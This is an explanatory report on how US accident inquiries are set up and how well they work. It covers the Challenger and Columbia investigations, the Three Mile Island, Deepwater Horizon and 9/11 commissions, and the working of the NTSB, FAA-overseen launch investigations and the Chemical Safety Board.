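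Feynman believed that every other commissioner had some connection that limited what they could say, such as Sally Ride's job at NASA or Kutyna's in the Air Force. He thought himself free of such ties, although NASA's acting administrator, William Graham, had been his student and had recruited him to the commission.

Kutyna, an insider, phoned Feynman, an outsider, early in the inquiry to ask what cold does to rubber seals. Feynman wrote that the call gave him the clue for which he later got much of the credit. The commission was better off with both insiders and outsiders, provided that at least one member was independent enough to refuse to sign its report.

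### Poor communication or poor engineering?

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) appeared on October 29, after ten hearings with 60 witnesses. The committee agreed with the commission that the booster joint had failed because of a faulty design. The committee worked partly from the commission's own database, so its finding was not an entirely independent check. The committee also called the commission's efforts a model for future presidential commissions.

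The committee disagreed with the Rogers Commission about the deeper cause. The commission had stressed that the people who decided to launch did not know important facts, while the committee blamed "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by senior people at NASA and its contractors. It found that information about the joint had reached every level of shuttle management, but nobody suggested grounding the fleet. NASA kept flying and planned to spend 27 months on a repair.

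Some of the best evidence for the committee's view comes from the Rogers Commission itself, which found that an August 1985 briefing on the O-rings at NASA headquarters had been detailed enough to require action before the next flight. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California also told Feynman about scorched O-rings before the commission first met.

Headquarters knew less about temperature. After the cold launch of January 1985, an 18-page analysis warned that low temperatures made a gas leak more likely. By the time it reached the top-level flight review, it had shrunk to a single chart with no mention of temperature. The committee therefore better explains why NASA was still using the joint in 1986, while the commission's account is stronger on why NASA launched that morning.

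The remedy depends on whether managers didn't receive warnings or didn't understand them, because new reporting channels do little to fix the second problem. The committee complained that NASA's internal communications contained so much material that readers had trouble finding what was important.

The committee also criticised Congress, including itself. It wrote that NASA's drive towards 24 flights a year had contributed directly to unsafe launches, and that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure. This was a fairly candid admission from a committee that had authorised the shuttle's funding for years. The commission had criticised the flight schedule too, but had largely left Congress to examine its own role.

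### Did the managers break the rules?

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission argued that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to prevent a predictable accident. In her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that managers had followed NASA's rules and, over several years, had come to accept growing damage to the joints as normal. She called this the normalization of deviance.

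The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), which drew heavily on Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, describes how engineers came to accept O-ring erosion. The first erosion violated the booster joint's design, but engineers concluded that the joint could tolerate it. That decision set a precedent, so they treated later erosion of the same kind as expected, and each slightly worse case widened the range of damage they regarded as familiar. Several trouble-free flights usually followed a bad one, which made the problem look less urgent, and each decision seemed reasonable to the people making it.

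On this view, Feynman was unfair to compare the launches to Russian roulette, because players know that the next shot may be fatal. The board argued that NASA's managers saw no such danger at the time. The House committee concluded that Challenger's final flight readiness review had followed established procedure, which lends Vaughan some support.

But some people did see the danger. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, warning that the company risked losing a flight and the launch pad with it. Bob Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report that October with the word "HELP!" and later told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

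The House committee thought the head of Marshall's shuttle projects office might have violated NASA policy by not reporting the teleconference to his superior in Washington, so it is unclear whether everyone followed the rules. Vaughan's account explains very well how most of NASA became comfortable with eroded O-rings, but it is less convincing about the people who received specific warnings. The Columbia board accepted that individuals remain responsible for their decisions.

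### Columbia

NASA made many of the changes the commission had asked for. In a fortieth-anniversary article, David Ariosto lists a new safety office, an overhaul of contractor oversight and redesigned boosters. The shuttle returned to flight in September 1988 and flew 87 missions without a major accident.

On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam from the external tank had struck the shuttle's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but managers never obtained them.

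NASA already had a plan for such an accident. SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003) shows that NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, could activate an investigation board himself. According to SpaceRef's *NASA Announces Space Shuttle Columbia Accident Investigation Board (The Gehman Board)*, he did so within days and chose as chairman Harold Gehman, a retired admiral who had co-chaired the inquiry into the attack on the warship USS Cole. The procedure was fast, but it let the agency under investigation pick the investigators and write their instructions. The timetable gave them 60 days.

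On February 6, sixteen members of the House Science Committee asked the President for a broader and more independent board, citing the Rogers Commission's charter as a model. NASA revised the existing board's charter that day. In a letter published by SpaceNews (2003), Representative Bart Gordon called the revision a step in the right direction but said it would not give the board the independence it needed.

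O'Keefe faced a joint House-Senate hearing on February 12. AIP reported that many of the questions in the four-hour hearing concerned the board's composition and independence, and that the cause of the accident was not the main subject. Sherwood Boehlert, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, wanted a written guarantee that the board would not need NASA's approval for how it worked, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Panel Autonomy Avowed*.

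O'Keefe gave way, and the new charter removed any requirement to coordinate with NASA or wait for its approval, according to a NASA release carried by SpaceNews. Fox News reported in *Rules Governing Columbia Investigative Board Changed to Reflect Independence From NASA* that the charter also gave the board final authority over the NASA employees who assisted it and let it use people from outside the agency.

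The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also wanted changes. According to an appendix to its report, it proposed a new charter in its first week and decided to have its own technical staff so that it could run tests without relying on NASA. The board eventually had 13 members, including Sally Ride, and about 120 investigators. Its inquiry took nearly seven months, according to its *Report Synopsis*. The board also broadened its own mandate to cover NASA's history, its budgets and the political decisions behind them.

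### Which reforms had lapsed

In chapter 8 of its report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents and concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the first. Later management decisions had undone many of the changes made after Challenger.

NASA had cut its safety staff to save money before Challenger, and did so again before Columbia, believing that contractors would take on more of the work. The safety engineers who remained depended on the shuttle programme they were supposed to check. One person held at least three safety positions. No safety representative took part in the Challenger teleconference, and the safety representatives at the meetings about Columbia's foam strike only listened and agreed.

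Oversight of contractors had weakened as well. NASA gave more of its work to private companies while cutting the staff who supervised them, so it relied more on engineering judgements that it was less able to check. During Columbia's flight, Boeing's engineers estimated the damage by applying a computer model to an impact 400 times outside the model's validated limits. NASA's staff did not know the model well enough to challenge the result.

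Schedule pressure had also returned. NASA's managers had set a February 2004 launch date for a section of the International Space Station, and delays elsewhere had used up the slack. After foam caused damage on a flight in October 2002, managers postponed the deadline for dealing with the problem until after Columbia's mission.

The most discouraging finding is that NASA had not learned the lesson of the temperature chart. Seventeen years after Challenger, it still had no systematic procedure for spotting trends, and the Columbia board was surprised at how long the agency took to assemble trend data on request. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence, but engineers had again examined the incidents one at a time.

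Some of the reforms caused new trouble. After Challenger, NASA began to separate "in-family" problems, which fell within its experience, from "out-of-family" ones, so that the unfamiliar problems would get more attention. NASA classed foam strikes as in-family, so they got less. The board also thought the number of changes since 1986 had encouraged people at NASA to believe the system was safe.

The hardware repair lasted, but much of the reorganisation did not. The loss rate fell from one in the first 25 flights to one in the next 88, but with only one accident in each period, the difference could be due to chance.

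### What the inquiries could control

The President created the Rogers Commission and NASA created the Columbia board, yet both traced an accident to the way NASA made decisions. Both depended heavily on NASA at first and did their best work after taking control of the investigation. The Rogers Commission removed the launch decision-makers from NASA's investigating teams, and the Columbia board rewrote its charter and hired its own people. Who appoints an inquiry therefore seems to matter less than who directs its staff and decides which evidence to collect. But the Columbia board became fully independent only after pressure from Congress, which a less prominent accident might not have drawn.

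Neither inquiry could set NASA's budget ten years later or stop a future administrator from cutting the safety office. The Columbia board cited research finding that organisations put money and attention into safety after a public failure, then drift back to old habits as memories fade and the usual pressures return. A longer follow-up might have slowed that drift. The Rogers Commission arranged an outside audit, but it did not cover the safety office or the flight rate.

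The Rogers Commission also had the advantage of investigating a government agency and a contractor that depended on it. An inquiry into a private company with no such ties would probably have needed the subpoena power that the commission managed without.

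## How were other commissions created, and what powers did they have over companies?

A president cannot give a commission the power to subpoena a company just by signing an order. Lawmakers quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Lawmakers propose giving spill commission subpoena authority* pointed out that the Constitution gives the president no general subpoena authority, so Congress has to pass a law. The White House offered the Rogers Commission subpoena power in 1986, but Reagan would have needed Congress to grant it.

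Congress has passed laws giving commissions subpoena power several times. *Subpoena Power and the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling Commission*, a fact sheet from a 2010 debate in Congress, lists four such commissions, which investigated President Kennedy's assassination, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the financial crisis of 2008. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted the same power but never got it.

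| Commission | Trigger | Days from event to creation | Legal basis | Subpoena power | Days from creation to final report | Main publications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | Three Mile Island accident, March 28, 1979 | 14 | Executive order | Yes, from Congress, 42 days after the order | 202 | Final report and more than 30 staff reports, many of them published |
| Rogers | Loss of Challenger, January 28, 1986 | 6 | Executive order | No | 123 | Final report, appendices and hearing transcripts |
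| 9/11 | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | 442 | Act of Congress | Yes, in the same act | 603 | Final report and staff monographs |
| Deepwater Horizon | Blowout of April 20, 2010 | 31 | Executive order | No | 235 | Final report and a separate chief counsel's report |

### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of one of the reactors. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. About half the core melted. Nobody died in the accident and little radiation escaped, but officials gave conflicting accounts of the danger for several days, and well over 100,000 people left the area.

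President Jimmy Carter created a commission two weeks after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Executive Order 12130* (1979) required it to examine the technical causes, the utility's role, and the record of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It also had to assess how well the public could learn what was happening. The order barred full-time executive branch employees from membership. In his *Remarks Announcing Establishment of the President's Commission on the Accident* (1979), Carter said he had appointed 11 people, with John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, as chairman.

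The order let the commission request information from federal agencies but gave it no power over the utility. Six weeks later, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 96-12* (1979) allowed the commission to subpoena testimony and evidence from the NRC "or any person", and to order an inspection of the plant. The courts could enforce an inspection order the same way as a subpoena.

The law also let the commission, with the Attorney General's approval, order people to testify after they invoked the right against self-incrimination. Federal law then stops prosecutors from using the testimony against that person, except in a case about lying. This is a sensible way to get witnesses who fear prosecution to talk, although it can make a later prosecution harder.

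The staff of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island took more than 150 depositions (formal interviews under oath) and reviewed hundreds of thousands of pages, according to its *Commission Operations and Methodology*. The commission held 12 days of public hearings. Its full-time staff grew to over 60 and included engineers, physicians, sociologists and journalists. The technical director and the head of the task force on the technical causes had both come from NASA.

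The commission accepted that the operators' mistakes had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but it also found that Metropolitan Edison, the utility, had trained them poorly and given them confusing procedures. More than 100 alarms went off in the control room early in the accident. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, had been warned of the problem. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake with the pumps. That plant was running at low power and was not damaged. One of the manufacturer's engineers urged the company to send its customers clear new instructions, but it had not done so by the time of the accident.

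The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) was as critical of the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as it was of the company. An inquiry limited to the company would have missed the regulator's failures. The commission found the NRC "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not put safety first. The NRC also had a habit of labelling a problem "generic" when it affected several plants, which let it license each of them without solving the problem.

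The Kemeny Commission recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the five but gave the chairman more power. He also set up a Nuclear Safety Oversight Committee by executive order in March 1980, and the Office of Management and Budget (1980) circulated a draft bill to establish it by law. By the end of 1979, the nuclear utilities had already founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends inspectors into its members' plants.

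### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas surged up from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had pumped the cement meant to seal the bottom of the well, so each company had reason to blame the other two.

Obama's *Executive Order 13543* (2010) created a commission of up to seven members to examine the root causes of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission could "request" documents from private companies. It had to avoid disrupting any civil or criminal case over the spill and consult the Justice Department about its activities.

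The House of Representatives voted 420 to 1 on June 23 to give the commission subpoena power. The bill was still weaker than the 1979 law, according to the debate in the Congressional Record, *Granting Subpoena Power to Commission Investigating BP Deepwater Oil Spill* (2010), because the Attorney General could block a subpoena that was likely to interfere with a criminal investigation or with civil litigation involving the United States. Doc Hastings, who led for the Republicans, supported the bill but complained that it set no firm deadline for the Attorney General to object, while the commission had only six months.

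The bill then stalled in the Senate, where a single objection can stop a bill from passing without a full debate. Jim DeMint, a Republican, objected in July on behalf of an unnamed colleague, according to *GOP Still Thwarting Spill Panel*, a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. By autumn, supporters had tried and failed four times to pass the bill. International Business Times' *Push to empower Obama's spill panel fails again* reported that the fourth attempt might have succeeded if Jeanne Shaheen, the Democrat behind it, had also accepted a second commission. Party leaders in Congress would have named that commission's ten members, and Obama only its chairman. Shaheen had voted for the idea in committee, but her spokesman now called it a "poison pill".

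Republicans feared that a Democratic-leaning commission would treat the oil industry unfairly, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oil spill panel*. They had some reason to object to the membership, since several members had publicly opposed new offshore drilling and none was a petroleum engineer. An Associated Press article that Hastings put into the record noted that the Rogers Commission had seven engineering and aviation experts and three other scientists among its 13 members. These were reasons to appoint different commissioners or to require votes from both parties before a subpoena, but not to let BP withhold documents.

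Obama had asked for $15 million for the commission, but Congress removed funding for it before leaving for its August recess, according to SEJ's *Deep-Sixing the Facts* (2010).

### Getting evidence without a subpoena

Fred Bartlit, the commission's chief counsel, therefore had to ask for cooperation. He had been trial counsel in the hearings on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that exploded in 1988. Many of those involved agreed to talk, including rig crew, cementers and BP's engineers, some of whom met his team repeatedly. BP also shared the supporting documents for its internal investigation. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) thanks all three companies for their help. The commission made up for its members' lack of drilling experience by hiring a science adviser who had spent 33 years at Shell.

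The most important evidence concerned the cement. Bartlit's team asked Halliburton for samples of the ingredients. Chevron, a BP competitor, tested them in its Houston laboratory and could not produce a stable foam cement. Bartlit then asked Halliburton for every test it had run.

The Los Angeles Times' *Tests warned of cement problems before well's blowout* (2010) reports that the records showed four tests of the cement. The cement was unstable in two February tests of a slightly different recipe, and Halliburton sent BP the results of only one. A third test, about a week before the blowout, also failed, though Bartlit thought the laboratory might have run it incorrectly. The fourth succeeded after a change of procedure, but Bartlit could not tell whether Halliburton had finished it before pumping the cement.

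Halliburton replied that the February tests were on a different mixture and that the third test had used the wrong amount of cement. It added that BP had changed the recipe after the fourth test, and that nobody had tested the new version for stability. This may have shifted some of the blame to BP, but it also meant that the cement had gone into the well without that test.

Halliburton had little hope of keeping its damaging records secret, because the Justice Department was running a criminal investigation and could demand them, and the company would have looked worse for refusing to hand them over. Sean Grimsley, Bartlit's deputy and a colleague at his law firm, credited "the sheer force of his reputation and moral authority" in Masich's *Fred Bartlit* (2010), a profile in a Denver legal newspaper. Facing South's *Oil spill commission's missing document adds insight to Gulf investigation*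 (2010) reported that environmental groups criticised Bartlit because his firm had once represented Halliburton. Neither his reputation nor that connection seems necessary to explain why Halliburton handed over the records.

The Coast Guard and the offshore drilling regulator also collected evidence alongside the commission, through a joint investigation. According to BSEE, the agency that now regulates offshore safety, that investigation took testimony from more than 80 witnesses and held the rig's failed blowout preventer, the valve assembly meant to shut the well in an emergency. A voluntary inquiry probably works much better when other investigators can compel cooperation, so the Deepwater case is weak evidence that a commission could manage on voluntary cooperation alone.

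Relying on goodwill worked least well when witnesses disagreed. At a hearing on November 8, 2010, Bartlit said that he could not put people under oath and could only pass on what they had told him, according to the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Markey, Capps Point to Oil Spill Commission's Lead Counsel's Testimony* (2010). He wanted to question the three companies' people together to find out whom to believe. He particularly wanted to know why an experienced crew had accepted a pressure test that showed the well was leaking. Some of the men who knew had died or were too badly hurt to take part, so even with a subpoena he would have learned only part of the answer.

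At the same hearing Bartlit said that his team had not found "a single instance" of anyone consciously choosing money over safety. Sixty scientists publicly challenged him. A commission document that surfaced soon afterwards listed 11 decisions by the companies that had increased the risk and might have saved time, on a rig that cost BP about $1.5 million a day. The commission's spokesman said that the two were consistent, and that Bartlit had wanted to avoid blaming the dead. Both can be true, since people can take repeated shortcuts without ever weighing money against safety. But Bartlit's claim was about what people had been thinking, which he was poorly placed to judge without sworn testimony.

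His team's final report was harsher. It traced every technical failure to management errors by the companies and found that BP had no process to ensure that saving time did not increase overall risk. The commission also held the industry and the government responsible. Scientific American's *Safety First* quotes its conclusion that "the root causes are systemic" and that a similar blowout might well happen again without significant reform.

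### The 9/11 Commission

The commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, mainly examined government agencies, but its mandate also covered commercial aviation, including the airlines. Unlike the other three commissions, it was not the president's idea.

George W. Bush's White House at first opposed an independent inquiry, arguing that the intelligence committees of Congress, which began a joint investigation in February 2002, could better protect secrets. Relatives of the dead lobbied members of Congress for an independent inquiry and rallied outside the Capitol in June. In September two of them testified at the joint investigation's first public hearing, and two days later the White House announced that it would support a commission.

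The two sides then bargained over who would control the commission. The final law, which Bush signed on November 27, 2002, gave each party five of the ten seats. Bush chose the chairman, and congressional leaders chose the other nine members. The commission could issue a subpoena only if the chairman and vice chairman agreed or six members voted for it, so neither party could issue one alone. Bush's first choice as chairman, Henry Kissinger, withdrew within weeks rather than reveal the clients of his consulting firm. Thomas Kean, a former governor of New Jersey, replaced him.

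The commission used its subpoena power even against agencies of an administration that had promised to cooperate. In the autumn of 2003 it learned that the Federal Aviation Administration had not handed over everything requested, and subpoenaed the agency. It subpoenaed the Defense Department soon afterwards.

A president can evidently create a commission within days if he wants to. If he doesn't, Congress can create one by law, but someone has to keep up the pressure for months, and politicians found the bereaved families unusually hard to refuse. An inquiry can also follow an accident that killed no one. Three Mile Island got its commission in two weeks because many people had been frightened and still did not know how much danger they had been in.

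### When commissions lead to reform

People often suspect that presidents appoint commissions to make a problem go away. The political scientist Kenneth Kitts gave this view some support in *Presidential Commissions and National Security* (2006), which examined inquiries from Pearl Harbor onwards and described them as damage control. A commission lets a president appear to act while putting off decisions, and it can lead Congress to hold back its own investigators, as happened for several months after Challenger.

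Amy Zegart, another political scientist, argued in *Blue Ribbons, Black Boxes* (2004) that this explains only some commissions. Presidents also use them to win public support for a policy, to gather information the government lacks, or to broker agreement among groups affected by the result. Most commissions are unrelated to disasters, so an account based on famous scandals will make commissions in general look more defensive than they are.

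In *Terrorism and National Security Reform* (2011), Jordan Tama compared the results of national security commissions and found that they could bring about real change, especially when a crisis had prompted them and their mandate was narrow. A crisis makes politicians willing to act but often leaves them divided over what to do. If respected people from both parties then agree on a list of measures, politicians find it safer to support the list than to oppose it.

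These findings are compatible, because a president may appoint a commission to buy time and then lose control of it. Its members have reputations of their own and can refuse to sign a weak report. The White House had resisted the 9/11 Commission, whose report came out in July 2004, during a presidential election campaign. The families lobbied for it, and that December Bush signed a law enacting its main proposal, a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the country's intelligence agencies. The commission's mandate was about as broad as any commission's, so a narrow one is clearly not essential.

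The Deepwater Horizon commission also followed a crisis, but its report appeared six months after BP capped the well and soon after Republicans won control of the House. The administration had already begun to break up the old drilling regulator, but Congress did much less. Like the 9/11 commissioners, the oil spill commissioners continued as a private group after their commission closed and published grades for the government's progress. In April 2012, two years after the blowout, they gave Congress a D.

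## How do permanent accident investigation boards work?

After the attacks of September 11, the United States took 442 days to create a commission. A permanent board avoids that delay because Congress has already decided what it will investigate, so nobody has to persuade a president to open an inquiry. The NTSB investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines, according to the form that companies sign when they join one of its investigations.

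The NTSB has about 400 employees, and its publications give different figures for its caseload. *The Investigative Process* gives about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 accidents in other kinds of transport, while *The Party System*, updated in March 2025, gives about 2,000 and 500. Even the lower figures come to about three cases a year per employee, so most cases get far less attention than an airliner crash.

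### The first days

When the NTSB hears of an accident, the managers responsible for that kind of transport decide whether to send investigators. For a major accident they send a Go Team, a group of specialists under an investigator-in-charge. Each specialist runs a working group in one field. The survival factors group, for example, documents injuries, the evacuation and the work of the fire crews. The NTSB says that one of its five board members goes along as spokesperson, with a press officer and someone to help the victims' families.

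The team sets up a command post as close to the site as it can, usually in a hotel. At a first meeting it defines the working groups and names the parties that will lend it staff. The groups then meet every evening to report progress, and NTSB guidance (2024) bars journalists, lawyers and the parties' press officers from these meetings. According to an older NTSB handbook, the *Aviation Investigation Manual*, a major investigation can involve more than 100 technical specialists from up to a dozen parties.

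Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly removes, hides or withholds part of a crashed aircraft without authority faces up to ten years in prison. The civil penalty for breaking the rules of an aircraft investigation is at most $1,000 a day, a small sum for an airline.

The board sends flight recorders to its own laboratory in Washington, so it doesn't need the airline or the manufacturer to read the most important data for it. The laboratory processed 529 recording devices in fiscal 2025, according to Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?*.

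### Why the companies take part

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, is by law a party to every aviation investigation by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB chooses the other parties, typically the airline, the manufacturers and the unions. It accepts only organisations with useful expertise, and their representatives report to its investigators.

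Critics worry about the parties' stake in the outcome, since a manufacturer that lends its engineers to an investigation may soon be sued for damages. The engineers could help their employer without lying, by being slow to mention an old test or by repeatedly steering the group towards pilot error. They also see the evidence long before the victims' lawyers do, and the families have no experts of their own in the working groups.

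The NTSB replies that it could not investigate accidents without the parties. An agency of 400 people cannot employ experts on every aircraft, locomotive and pipeline valve in service. The NTSB also limits the parties' influence. They help collect the facts and check the factual reports for accuracy, but take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report. They may propose findings and recommendations, which go into a public file, so anyone can see what each company wanted the board to conclude.

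This reply is convincing when the parties have opposing interests. An airline has a strong incentive to point out a manufacturer's mistake, and a pilots' union will challenge them both. The reply is less convincing when only one company understands the machine, because no other party would notice if it left something out.

The FAA automatically takes part in NTSB investigations, which also looks awkward because its own decisions may have contributed to the accident. However, this role does not seem to protect the FAA much. After the collision near Washington in January 2025, the NTSB's chairwoman publicly backed a bill to restrict exemptions the FAA had overseen.

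### The docket, the hearing and the vote

For an aviation accident, the board typically publishes a preliminary report within about two weeks. It later places the working groups' factual reports in the public docket, an open file on the case, so lawyers, journalists and rival engineers can study much of the evidence before the board reaches a conclusion.

The board sometimes also holds a hearing. It calls witnesses who have new information, who need to clarify something, or whose evidence it thinks the public should hear. They testify under oath, and only board members, staff and the parties may question them, according to the NTSB. The public can attend or watch online.

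Staff then work out the sequence of events and draft a report with a proposed probable cause. In many cases, the director of the relevant office can approve the report. Major reports go to the board members, who deliberate and vote at a public meeting in Washington. Neither the parties nor the families may speak to the members during that meeting.

A permanent board starts sooner than a commission but doesn't necessarily finish sooner, because its investigators have other cases and no president is waiting for the report. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months. The Rogers Commission, which had only the Challenger accident to investigate and thousands of people to help it, took four months.

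### Keeping the report out of court

The federal rule that keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages is older than the board. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 contained a version of it for aviation.

The rule covers the report containing the board's conclusions, including probable cause, but not the investigators' factual reports, which litigants may use. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes this distinction and also restricts testimony by board employees, partly to preserve the board's impartiality and partly to avoid spending public money on private disputes.

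Without the rule, a single sentence on probable cause could decide a lawsuit worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Every party would fight over the wording, and companies would send people chosen for their caution instead of their knowledge. The rule reduces this pressure but does not eliminate it, because a damaging report still affects a company's reputation and its willingness to settle.

Courts also apply the rule to experts. In Olympic Air v. Helicopter Technology, a case in Washington state, the judge threw out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. An expert who agrees with the board has to reach the same conclusion from the underlying evidence.

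The rule often suits defendants. After an airliner crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the injured and bereaved planned to use the NTSB's report at trial. General Electric, the engine maker, and United, the airline, asked the judge to exclude it (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1991). The people suing the two companies over their conduct had to prove the cause of the crash without the most authoritative account of it. The public docket eases this burden, because claimants can at least start from facts the government has gathered.

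Cockpit recordings have separate protection. A court can order their release to a litigant only if the public transcript is not enough for a fair trial, and must then limit their use to that case. Without this protection, crews would worry that their last words or an embarrassing private conversation might be broadcast on the news.

### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The board's staff stay in touch with the recipients of each recommendation, track the recipients' responses and lobby for action. The collision near Washington shows how slow this process can be.

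On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, outside Washington, killing 67 people. Much of the argument that followed was about the aircraft tracking system ADS-B. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, and ADS-B In shows the pilot the positions of others. Military aircraft could fly near busy airports without broadcasting their positions.

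In December 2025 the Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would have required both halves of the system in congested airspace. The bill then stalled in the House, where Sam Graves, the chairman of the transport committee, wanted to see the NTSB's final report before deciding how to proceed.

The board had approved its findings before the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing in February 2026. Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman and the sponsor of the ROTOR Act, asked NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy whether the accident would have occurred if the act had been law. "No, it wouldn't have occurred," she replied, according to Roll Call's *NTSB chair says Senate bill could have prevented DC air crash*. She must have meant a law already in full effect, since she also told the committee that some measures would have to wait for new FAA rules.

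Graves and three other House leaders said they were working on broader legislation and that safety required "full and fair consideration" of all the board's recommendations. This was a respectable reason to take more time, but the board's thoroughness thereby gave the House grounds to delay a measure the board already supported. Homendy urged Congress to pass the ROTOR Act at once and deal with the rest separately.

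In late July the NTSB was still pressing the House and Senate to reconcile their competing bills (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). By mid-November negotiators had agreed on ADS-B In but not on the military provisions (Walsh, 2026, *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*). They announced a final agreement on December 7, more than 22 months after the collision, but Congress still has to pass it. *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026) says that the text ends the military exemption for routine flights and gives the FAA a year to change its rules to match.

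At the February hearing, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked whether Congress should make the board's recommendations on the collision legally binding. Homendy said yes, adding that a law could refer to the report and require the recipients to comply. This seems reasonable for a single accident, because Congress can read the list before it votes. Making all future recommendations binding would be a mistake. The NTSB would become a regulator that had to defend its costs in court, and the companies that now lend it engineers would have a much stronger reason to resist its findings.

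### When the operator investigates itself

Commercial spaceflight also has permanent investigators, but they seldom lead an investigation. In *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 50 mishaps in 433 launches from 2000 to mid-January 2023, about 12%. The FAA was in charge of 49 of the investigations, and each time it let the launch company investigate its own failure.

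The exception was the only fatal case, in which Scaled Composites' SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight in October 2014, killing a crew member. The NTSB led that investigation. A former FAA official told GAO that the FAA, fearing it lacked the resources, had asked the NTSB to take over. But NTSB officials said they had started the investigation on their own authority and informed the FAA.

The government also takes part in operator-led investigations. A company needs an FAA-approved plan for investigating mishaps before it can get a launch licence. The FAA can attend meetings, see the data and require more work. In one case, a company concluded that a piece of hardware had not been qualified for flight, and the FAA told it to find out what it could have done differently as an organisation. Testing the final assembly would probably have revealed the fault.

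FAA officials gave two reasons for relying on the companies to investigate. They said that each rocket is so specialised that its builders know it best, and that in-house investigations would take 10 to 20 times longer. The NTSB also cites builders' expertise to justify its party system, but it uses company engineers without letting the company run the investigation. The longer timeline is a reason to hire more investigators, although hiring enough to investigate every failed launch in which nobody was in danger would be wasteful.

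The officials also said that they did not believe any operator had ever failed to report a violation it found during an investigation. This is weak evidence, because the FAA relies on the companies to report such violations and might not know about any they did not report.

GAO found that the FAA had no criteria for deciding when a company should lead its own investigation and had never evaluated whether the process worked. Most of the people GAO interviewed supported the arrangement, but some doubted that companies could credibly investigate themselves. GAO recommended that the FAA write criteria and evaluate the process, and the FAA agreed to do both.

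The FAA also has a legal duty to promote the industry it regulates. Since 2020 it has let some companies fly again before they find the root cause of a mishap, provided that no system essential to public safety caused it. By March 2023 it had done so four times. This may be a sensible way to handle a lost satellite, but the FAA bases its decision partly on the company's own list of safety-critical systems.

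Under a 2022 agreement with the FAA, the NTSB leads the investigation if anyone is killed or seriously injured, or if debris hits outside property in a way that could have killed someone. The FAA and the operator normally investigate other failures. The NTSB proposed a rule in 2021 that would give its investigations priority, but the FAA and others objected that it would expand the board's authority, and the rule was still pending when GAO reported. The industry also had no formal system for sharing what each company learned, so companies might learn nothing from a competitor's near miss.

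### The Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) applies the NTSB's approach to industrial accidents. Congress authorised it in 1990, and it began work in 1998. It has just over 40 employees and cannot enforce its recommendations, but companies tend to adopt them, according to TribLive, a Pennsylvania news site. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Threatens Key OSHA Ally With Plan for Chemical Safety Cuts* reported that the five-member board has not been full since 2011.

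The board can still produce important findings quickly. On May 26, 2026, a tank at a paper mill in Longview, Washington, failed and released about 900,000 gallons of caustic liquid, killing 11 people. Three months later the CSB published an interim report, described in ABC13 Houston's *Washington chemical tank was called unfit for service before deadly failure* (2026). A contractor had inspected the tank in July 2025 and called it "not fit for continued service" unless repaired, but the company had neither repaired it nor taken it out of use. The CSB had not yet determined the cause, but owners of similar tanks could check their own inspection records without waiting for its final report.

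The board's survival is less certain. By January 2026 the Trump White House had tried to abolish it in five budget requests, and Congress had refused each time. Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* reported that Congress had given it $14 million to operate until September 30, 2026. The President again proposed ending its funding for the following year, according to the CSB's *Budget Request FY 2027*. An agency with a permanent mandate can therefore still face the threat of closure year after year.

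### The Cyber Safety Review Board

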